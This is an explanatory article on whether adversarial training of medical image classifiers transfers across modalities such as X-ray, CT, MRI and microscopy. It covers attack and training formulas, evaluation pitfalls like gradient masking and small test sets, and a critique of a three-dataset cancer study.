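# Does adversarial training transfer across medical imaging modalities?

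## Adversarial training, imaging modalities and three meanings of transfer

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered image and its correct label. Much of the method's early development used handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Hospitals use other imaging modalities, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), microscope images of stained tissue, photographs of the retina (fundus photography) and magnified photographs of the skin (dermoscopy). Pixel statistics can differ considerably between modalities. Whether protection transfers from one modality to another depends partly on those differences and partly on what "transfer" means.

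An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) tested such images on medical models in an early study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They took ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public chest X-rays to recognise pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. It was right on 94.9% of unaltered test images. An attack then changed each pixel by at most 0.02 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. People could not see the changes, but the model's accuracy fell to 0% and its average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%. Accuracy also fell to 0% for classifiers of retinal images (from 91.0%) and skin images (from 87.6%).

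In a more recent test, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026), accuracy fell less. The attack targeted a different network, which classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when each pixel could change by at most 0.021. The test used only 150 images, so the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about 54% to 70%. Much of the difference between 0% and 62% at nearly the same limit is probably due to the attacks, since Finlayson and colleagues used twenty steps and Gabriel and Yusuf used one, but the models and tasks also differ.

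### How the attacks work

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

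$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel's value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Software then clips any values outside the valid pixel range.

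Such small steps do so much damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $m = 0.001$ the score shifts by about 3, enough to raise a two-class probability from 50% to 95%. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out, and with equal-sized weights it typically shifts the score by less than 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to occur.

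Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects its direction each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript $t$ is the step number, and $\alpha$ is the step size, usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. $\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of all images in which every pixel is within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside this range to the nearest permitted value. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, whereas FGSM computes it only once, so PGD works better where the loss surface is curved.

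Both formulas need gradients, and computing them exactly requires the model's architecture and weights. An attack with access to these is a white-box attack. An attacker could get this access at a hospital that trains a model jointly with other institutions, because each participant holds a copy of the weights. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of such models, assumes an attacker who has compromised a machine at one of the institutions. A black-box attacker has no such access. One common method is to attack a substitute model and try the resulting images on the real target. Finlayson and colleagues did this with an independently trained network of the same architecture, and accuracy fell to 15.1% for their X-ray classifier and 37.9% for their skin classifier.

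### Training against the attack

The standard form of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the image. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ limits how much any single pixel can change, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner problem is to find the most harmful permitted change to each image, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under those changes. The objective covers only images from $\mathcal{D}$.

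One training step begins with a small batch of labelled images and the current weights. The algorithm copies each image and moves the copy to a random point within the budget. It then runs PGD on the copies for a set number of steps with the weights frozen. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Next the model classifies the attacked copies, and the algorithm compares its answers with the original labels, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a short way downhill:

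$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i', y_i)$$

where $m$ is now the number of images in the batch, $x_i'$ the attacked copy of image $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. The algorithm then discards the attacked copies. When the same photograph comes round again the weights have changed, and so has the attack. The procedure can start from random weights or from an already trained model, in which case its name is adversarial fine-tuning.

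PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so it is not obvious that training against it works. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the runs ended at very similar loss values, so a much worse perturbation is at least hard to find by following gradients. They also cited Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the true worst case is a valid direction for improving the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. Their defended CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. This is far from full protection, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack used.

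Two common variants keep clean images in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss, with $\alpha$ (here a weight, not a step size) set to 0.5:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x', y)$$

TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, penalises any difference between the model's output $f_\theta$ on the clean image and its output on the attacked one:

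$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ controls how much clean accuracy is traded for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images also has side effects in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal features by the statistics of the current batch. Every version needs much more computation, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Medical researchers still use adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports substantially better resistance to two families of attack in a model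 that judges CT image quality, with no loss of performance on its main task.

### Fixed and regenerated adversarial examples

The term "adversarial training" is also used for a method that takes less computation. The researcher attacks an ordinary model once, stores the altered images, adds them to the training set and trains again. However, a white-box attacker will target the new model, which these images were not made to fool.

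*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that, on CIFAR-10, one attack fooled the original classifier 99% of the time. After retraining with 50,000 stored adversarial images, the classifier got 90.13% of the adversarial test images right. But a new attack, DeepFool, which had access to the retrained classifier's gradients, still succeeded at a high rate. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) similarly reports that retraining stopped about 90% of the known adversarial examples, but that new ones were easy to make.

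The clearest comparison comes from outside imaging. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers to predict income from census records. They trained one version on clean data plus ten attacked copies made against a frozen, undefended model, and another with newly generated attacks throughout training. The table gives results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The attack is PGD, run against each finished model with a budget of 0.3 in standardised units.

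| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.27% | 62.75% |
| Fixed adversarial examples | 78.61% | 4.45% |
| Regenerated adversarial examples | 77.53% | 74.20% |

The fixed set was far worse than no defence, and its clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. One plausible reason is that an attack pushes each example away from its true label, so the direction of the push reveals the label. A model that sees the same pushes repeatedly can learn to use them as clues, and a new attack then only has to plant the opposite clue. This result comes from one dataset with six alterable columns, and the effect may be smaller in images, but its direction agrees with the image studies.

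Fixed adversarial examples can also give misleading test results. Mądry and colleagues attacked their defended CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD images made on an undefended copy of the network, and it scored 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. The same seven-step attack using the defended model's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. A study that reuses images made against the undefended model can therefore report that a defence restores almost all of the lost accuracy, even if the defended model would misclassify half the images when attacked directly.

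Stored or borrowed attacks have a legitimate use in defending against black-box attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trains on adversarial examples from both the current model and a fixed group of pre-trained models for this purpose, but the resulting networks are not robust to iterative white-box attacks.

### What differs between modalities

To a classifier, a medical image is a grid of numbers, and the modalities fill that grid in different ways.

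| Modality | Channels | Intensity scale | Texture and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | One, grey | Depends on exposure, detector and processing software | Smooth overlapping shadows of bone, heart and lung, in nearly the same layout each time |
| CT | One, grey | Hounsfield units, tied to physical density: air −1000, water 0 | Cross-sections of the body with clear edges, surrounded by uniform air |
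| MRI | One per type of scan | Arbitrary units that vary between scanners and settings | Fine contrast between soft tissues on a nearly black background |
| Microscopy of stained tissue | Three, colour | Camera colour values that shift with stain and scanner | Dense, repetitive cell texture, often filling the frame |

Fundus and dermoscopy images are colour photographs, with three channels like microscopy images. Researchers usually convert images from all these modalities to one format before training. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) resized images from four medical datasets to 224 by 224 pixels, converted grey images to three channels and scaled every value to between −1 and 1. The networks can then accept every image, but the original differences remain in the pixel values, and a perturbation budget of 0.02 corresponds to a different physical change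 in a CT slice than in a stained slide.

Dataset size varies as much within a modality as between modalities. The benchmark *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) collects twelve 2D and six 3D image datasets, ranging from about 100 items to about 100,000. According to *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025), it includes one chest X-ray set of 112,120 images and another of 5,856, along with 107,180 images of colon tissue and 10,015 of skin. The 3D sets hold 9,998 items in total, compared with 708,069 in the 2D sets. CT and MRI scanners produce volumes, and slicing one volume can yield hundreds of images of a single patient, so a large set of images may come from few patients. The benchmark's standard size of 28 by 28 pixels also removes most of the fine texture that distinguishes microscopy, which probably makes the modalities look more alike than they are.

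Two papers give reasons to expect such differences to affect robustness. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, conclude that attacks and defences designed for everyday photographs are hard to apply directly to medical images. They cite intensity distributions, channel layout, scarce and unbalanced data, and the fixed anatomy that recurs in every patient. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measure one possible factor, "label sharpness", which is roughly the degree to which images can resemble each other and still carry different labels. Radiological datasets scored higher on it than datasets of everyday photographs, and models trained on sharper datasets were easier to attack. However, the comparison does not rank CT against MRI or X-ray.

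Datasets from different modalities usually differ in other ways too. Curl and colleagues' four datasets have five to fourteen classes, and the chest X-ray set allows several diagnoses per image while the others allow only one. A gap in robustness between two modalities may come from the images, the task, the amount of data or the labels.

### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that adversarial training transfers across modalities can mean that the same training procedure works in every modality. To test this kind of transfer, called recipe transfer, a researcher uses the procedure to train a separate model from scratch in each modality and compares how well the models are protected. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) applied one algorithm, which combines adversarial training with data augmentation,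 to mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. It resisted attacks better than six alternatives in each modality. Such a comparison tests each model only on the modality it was trained on.

Model transfer means applying a single defended model to data it has not seen. The new data may belong to the same modality, as when a hospital buys a chest X-ray classifier trained on another hospital's images. The labels keep their meaning, and the change in scanner, patients or image processing is a distribution shift. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) defines the strict form of this test, in which the model is trained on several source domains and then tested on an unseen one without further training.

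If the new data come from another modality, the strict test often makes no sense. A network trained to detect pneumothorax has no meaningful output for a slide of colon tissue. Researchers must replace its final layer and train at least that layer on the new images. Alhamoud and colleagues classify this as transfer learning, in which the labels differ and the model is trained on target data. The experiment then tests whether the network's internal features remain robust after this retraining. Any robustness may come from the old training, the new training or both, so the experiment needs a comparison model that had the new training but not the old.

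These questions can have different answers. Alhamoud and colleagues trained with the weighted clean-plus-adversarial loss on four collections of non-medical images and tested with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. On familiar domains the recipe worked in all four, with robust accuracy between 52% and 76%. Results varied more on unseen domains. Robust accuracy fell from 76.0% to 56.7% in PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and from 52.9% to 4.0% in TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. Attacks don't explain all of the drop in TerraIncognita, because clean accuracy at the unseen camera sites was only 27.5%. The opposite could also happen. A recipe might fail on a few hundred MRI scans because there is too little data, while a model adversarially trained on 100,000 X-rays and then refitted to those scans keeps some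 protection.

Much of the literature uses "transferability" in another sense, the transfer of attacks between models. The attacked image stays the same and the model changes, as in the black-box attack on the pneumothorax classifier. High transferability of this kind is bad for the defender. Curl and colleagues measured it for seven networks on their four medical datasets. Among convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, images made on one model fooled another from 52.8% of the time on chest X-rays to 95.4% on skin images. They used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not fine-tune them on the medical data, so the figures are weak evidence about working diagnostic models. None of the networks was defended, so the figures also cannot show whether robustness transfers from one modality to another.

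## How to compare robustness between modalities fairly

A comparison of adversarial training in two modalities can mislead in four ways. The attack may have harmed the undefended model more in one modality than in the other. The same perturbation budget may allow different physical changes in each modality. The attack may be too weak to test the defence. The test set may be too small or include patients the model saw in training. Any of these problems can reverse a ranking even when every accuracy is calculated correctly.

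### Raw gain and recovery share

The obvious measure of a defence is the number of percentage points it adds to accuracy under attack. But if an attack lowered accuracy by only 30 points, a defence has only about 30 points to win back. Recovery share allows for this by dividing the gain by the loss:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

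Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{attacked}}$ are the undefended model's accuracies on unaltered and attacked images, and $A_{\text{defended}}$ is the defended model's accuracy under attack. A share of 0 means that the defence won nothing back, 1 means that it won back everything, and a negative share means that it did harm. Some invented numbers show how the ranking can change:

| | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Raw gain | Recovery share |
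|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality A | 90% | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 63% |
| Modality B | 90% | 60% | 85% | 25 points | 83% |

A's gain is twice B's, but B recovered a larger share of what it lost. Real data show a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained two-class models on fundus and skin images and attacked them with a budget of 1/255, or one grey level. The defence raised accuracy under attack from 12.8% to 57.5% on the fundus images and from 36.9% to 57.9% on the skin images. The fundus gain is more than double the skin gain, yet the models recovered almost the same share of their lost accuracy, 76% on fundus images and 75% on skin images.

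Recovery share is unstable when the attack did little damage, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also combines errors caused by the attack with errors the defended model makes on clean images. The defended fundus model was right on only 58.8% of clean images, compared with 71.3% for the undefended one, so 12.5 of the 13.8 percentage points it failed to recover were already missing before any attack. A fair comparison therefore needs both recovery share and clean accuracy.

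The number of classes also affects recovery share. An attack can't change the output of a model that gives every image the same answer. Such a model scores 50% on a balanced two-class task, so if an attack takes the ordinary model from 90% to 0%, the constant-answer model has a recovery share of 56%. With ten balanced classes, its share would be 11%. A two-class X-ray task and a ten-class microscopy task are therefore hard to compare by recovery share alone.

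### What a budget means in physical units

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI under perturbations of 0.004. The perturbation sizes are equal only on the pixel scale, so these results don't compare the modalities at equal attack strength.

On the scale from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. What one level means in a CT image depends on the window, the range of Hounsfield units that the software stretches from black to white. Everything outside the window becomes pure black or pure white. The physical change is the budget times the window's width:

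- In a window 1,500 units wide, typical for lungs, it is 0.004 × 1,500 = 6 Hounsfield units.
- In a brain window 80 units wide, it is 0.004 × 80 = 0.32 Hounsfield units.

Attack size can be compared with ordinary scanner noise. The noise varies with dose, slice thickness and reconstruction method, but a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 5 units is common in a head scan and 10 to 30 in a chest scan. If the noise is 20 units in the chest and 4 in the head, the same budget is 0.3 standard deviations in the chest and 0.08 in the head. Both attacks are smaller than the noise, but the chest attack is nearly four times as large relative to it.

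*When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, uses noise to set the perturbation budget. It measures perturbations by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ pixels has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by $\varepsilon$, so its perturbation has a norm of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. When $\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma$, a detector that measures only the norm can't distinguish the attack from noise. The model can still respond very differently to the two, because the attack's changes all push its output in the same direction. MRI has no physical unit to convert the budget into, but researchers can estimate the noise in a scan and express the budget as a multiple of it.

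Rounding creates another problem for very small budgets. A budget of 0.002 is 0.51 grey levels, but an ordinary 8-bit file stores only whole levels. When the attacked image is saved in this format, a pixel that moved by the full 0.51 rounds to the next level, which nearly doubles the change to 0.0039. A pixel that moved by less than half a level returns to its original value, and at a budget of 0.0019 every pixel does. An 8-bit image therefore allows no change within a budget of 0.002. The budget makes sense only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers straight to the model, or if the file stores finer steps. CT scanners usually store whole Hounsfield units, so the lung window's 3-unit change at this budget would survive in the scanner's file, but the brain window's 0.16-unit change would not.

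Preprocessing also changes what a budget allows. When pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.004 is only half a grey level. If software copies a grey X-ray into three colour channels, an attack that alters each channel separately can produce faint colours that no X-ray machine could record.

Some studies use different budgets for each modality. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. Under PGD, its adversarially trained eight-layer network scored 82.1% on X-rays and 82.4% on skin images, but the test budgets were 10 for X-rays and 1 for skin, evidently in grey levels. The training budgets were 3 and 1, so the X-ray network also faced an attack more than three times as large as any in its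 training. For OCT, the training budget of 10 was larger than the test budget of 4. A curve of accuracy against budget for each modality would make such results much easier to compare.

### Gradient masking and weak attacks

An attack may fail because of its own limitations rather than the strength of the defence. One common cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients no longer lead to them. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or stops, and the model appears robust.

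Extreme confidence is enough to make a model look more robust than it is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, and it may be rounded to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was still 79.7% under an improved version of PGD using cross-entropy, but fell to 40.2% under a combination of four attacks. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

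In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on masking. They broke six completely and one partly. Some defences contained steps with no usable derivative, such as certain image-cleaning filters. They ran the filter normally but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computations made gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables. They found no sign of masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

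They also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

Two of these signs appear in medical studies. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, and accuracy on the top-ranked disease rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. They suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works and has no fixed budget. It succeeded on 52% of images before adversarial training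 and 7% afterwards. An attack with no fixed budget should succeed almost every time, so it probably got stuck often, even on the undefended model. The drop to 7% may therefore overstate the protection. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list of signs does not cover every form of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still rely on it.

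### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic version is:

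$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The $s$ values are the model's raw scores. The numerator subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score of any wrong class, and the denominator subtracts the third-largest score from the largest. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales both equally, so inflated confidence can't make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients.

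Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. But AutoAttack is slow. In Dong and colleagues' tests on fundus images, it took 739 seconds, compared with 23 for PGD and 0.6 for FGSM. Using it instead of FGSM can change the result considerably. At a budget of 8/255 on a multi-class fundus task, the defence HAT scored 13.3% under FGSM but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. Another defence, MART, fell only from 39.2% to 36.7%.

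Many diagnostic tasks have only two classes, but the DLR formula needs at least three, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs at least four. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, report AutoAttack results on five medical datasets, including a two-class set of pneumonia X-rays. The standard DLR attack cannot run unchanged on that set, so AutoAttack may be a weaker test there than on the datasets with more classes.

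Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers tuned standard attack settings against existing defences, so these settings may fail against a new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, to break thirteen defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen.

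The attack must at least use the defended model's own gradients. Dong and colleagues' results show that attacking through another network can change which modality looks more robust. When they made PGD images on another network and passed them to their adversarially trained two-class models, accuracy at 8/255 was 55.8% on fundus images and 58.1% on skin images. When they attacked the same models directly, accuracy was 43.3% on fundus images and 35.1% on skin images.

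### Small test sets and shared patients

An accuracy is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of test images. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent images, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Dong and colleagues' fundus dataset leaves 240 images for testing, so the interval around their 43.3% runs from about 37% to 50%. The difference in accuracy between two modalities is more uncertain than either accuracy alone. With 150 images in each modality and accuracies of 70% and 60%, the interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −1 to 21 points. The formula for these intervals is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 150 images right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a better method, runs from 0% to about 2.5%.

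The interval also does not include variation between training runs. Rodriguez and colleagues trained each undefended network ten times on different random splits of the data. Under PGD, the accuracy of their 50-layer network on skin images averaged 43.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. With about 300 test images, sampling alone would explain a standard deviation of only about 3 points. They report single figures for the adversarially trained networks, so differences of several points between these networks could easily be due to chance.

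The formula assumes independent images, and neighbouring slices of one patient's scan are far from independent. Suppose a test set has 1,000 slices from 20 patients, 50 each, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5. The effective number of images is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + (50-1)\times 0.5} \approx 39$$

Two test sets of 1,000 images can provide very different amounts of evidence, because images from the same patient tend to give similar results. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for an X-ray set with one image per patient. It grows to about 14 points if the images come from only 40 patients and the model classifies either all or none of each patient's images correctly.

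If researchers split the data by image, slices from one patient can land in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Robust accuracy probably rises too, because adversarial training taught the model to keep its answer the same under small changes to a nearly identical image. The bias should be largest for CT and MRI, where each patient contributes many slices, so it could be mistaken for a difference between modalities. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this. Rodriguez and colleagues shuffled their datasets and mention no grouping by patient. The CT study of image quality used a plastic test object instead of patients, but it still kept related images together when dividing the data.

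### Reading AUC under attack

Many medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

Under attack, AUC can fall below 0.5 because the attacker knows the correct labels and can lower the scores of diseased images and raise those of healthy ones until the healthy images rank higher. In Dong and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, PGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended model's AUC from 0.710 to 0.117, meaning that a diseased image outranked a healthy one only about 12% of the time. Reversing the model's output would not fix this, because it would ruin the results on clean images and an attacker could reverse the attack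 too.

Adversarial training raised the AUC under this attack to 0.355, a recovery share of 40%, but that is still worse than guessing. A model that gave every image the same score would have an AUC of 0.5 under any attack and a recovery share of 65%, though it would be useless for diagnosis.

AUC can also stay high when the diagnosis is wrong. In one of Ghamizi and colleagues' tests, the attack pushed the model towards diseases that rarely occur together with the one it had predicted. One model kept an AUC of 0.81, but its top-ranked disease was right only 0.19% of the time. AUC measures how well a model ranks images for one disease, while the top diagnosis depends on how it ranks diseases for one image.

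## A three-modality cancer study and its distribution explanation

Abd El-Aziz, El-Khoribi and Khalifa (2024), in *RDMAA*, applied one form of adversarial training to three cancer datasets, which they describe as lung X-rays, microscope images of leukaemia and brain MRI. Accuracy under attack rose much more on the lung images than on the other two, and they attributed the difference to how the images are distributed. They used separate networks for each modality and never moved a defended network to another, so the study tests whether the training recipe transfers. Their explanation rests on six accuracies, several of which look different once the attacks and data are checked.

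### Datasets, networks and attacks

The lung set has 8,106 small grey images, each showing a spot in the lung that the network must classify as a nodule (a small round growth that may be cancerous) or not. The leukaemia set has 3,256 images of stained blood from 89 patients at a hospital in Tehran. *Early Diagnoses of Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Using YOLOv8 and YOLOv11* (2024) reports 504 benign images and three malignant classes: early (985), pre (963) and pro (804). The MRI set has 3,064 slices from 233 patients with brain tumours. *BTC-fCNN* reports 1,426 slices of glioma, 930 of pituitary tumour and 708 of meningioma.

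The networks are very small. Each has three convolutional layers, alternating with layers that halve the image's width and height, followed by two to four fully connected layers that produce the diagnosis. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues shrank the MRI and leukaemia blood images to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, and the lung images to 52 by 52 pixels with one channel. An attacker can therefore alter 12,288 values in an MRI or blood image but only 2,704 in a lung image. The team split each dataset at random, leaving 1,622 lung, 652 blood and 307 MRI images for testing.

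They attacked the networks with FGSM and three-step PGD, at budgets of 0.002 and 0.005. The main results are for 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. They searched for settings that gave a suitable success rate, not for the strongest attack within the budget.

For adversarial training, the researchers made one adversarial copy of every training image and trained on the originals and copies together. In each modality, they trained one network with FGSM copies and another with PGD copies. They describe this as data augmentation and don't mention regenerating the copies as the weights changed, so they appear to have kept the copies fixed, which takes less computation.

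### Gains and recovery shares

The table combines their accuracies with the gain from adversarial training and the recovery share.

| Dataset and attack | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarially trained | Gain | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, PGD | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 80% |
| Lung, FGSM | 90% | 35% | 86% | 51 points | 93% |
| Leukaemia, PGD | 86% | 36% | 68% | 32 points | 64% |
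| Leukaemia, FGSM | 86% | 66% | 78% | 12 points | 60% |
| MRI, PGD | 95% | 77% | 78% | 1 point | 6% |
| MRI, FGSM | 95% | 70% | 86% | 16 points | 64% |

Under FGSM, the lung network gained more than four times as many points as the leukaemia network. But the lung network had lost 55 points to FGSM and the leukaemia network only 20, so the leukaemia network had much less to recover. As a share of the points lost, the lung network's recovery was about one and a half times the leukaemia network's, and the leukaemia and MRI networks were almost level.

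Two differences remain after this correction. The lung networks still lead under both attacks, and the MRI network trained on PGD copies recovered only one of the 18 points lost to PGD, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its result.

Abd El-Aziz and colleagues do not report how accurate the adversarially trained networks were on clean images, so the MRI result is ambiguous. If clean accuracy stayed at 95%, the training did nothing against the attack, but if it fell to 80%, the training made the network almost immune to the attack and worse at diagnosing clean images.

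### An explanation without a measurement

Abd El-Aziz and colleagues summarise the gains as 40 to 50 points for the lung images and 10 to 20 points for the other two sets. They take this to mean that "the distribution of the original images and adversarial images are different" in MRI and microscopy. The wording is loose, but they probably mean that attacked images in these two modalities follow a different distribution from clean ones, so a network trained on both benefits less.

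They did not measure any such difference, either in the pixel statistics of clean and attacked images or in the features that the networks extract from them. Their only evidence is the size of the gains, which is what the explanation is supposed to explain. A test of the explanation would calculate a distance between clean and attacked images in each modality and check whether it is larger where training helped less, though three datasets would provide only three data points.

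The stated range of 10 to 20 points also does not match the tables. The leukaemia networks gained 32 points under PGD and 12 under FGSM, while the MRI networks gained 1 under PGD and 16 under FGSM. The explanation depends on grouping MRI with microscopy and separating both from lung, but under PGD, leukaemia is much closer to lung than to MRI.

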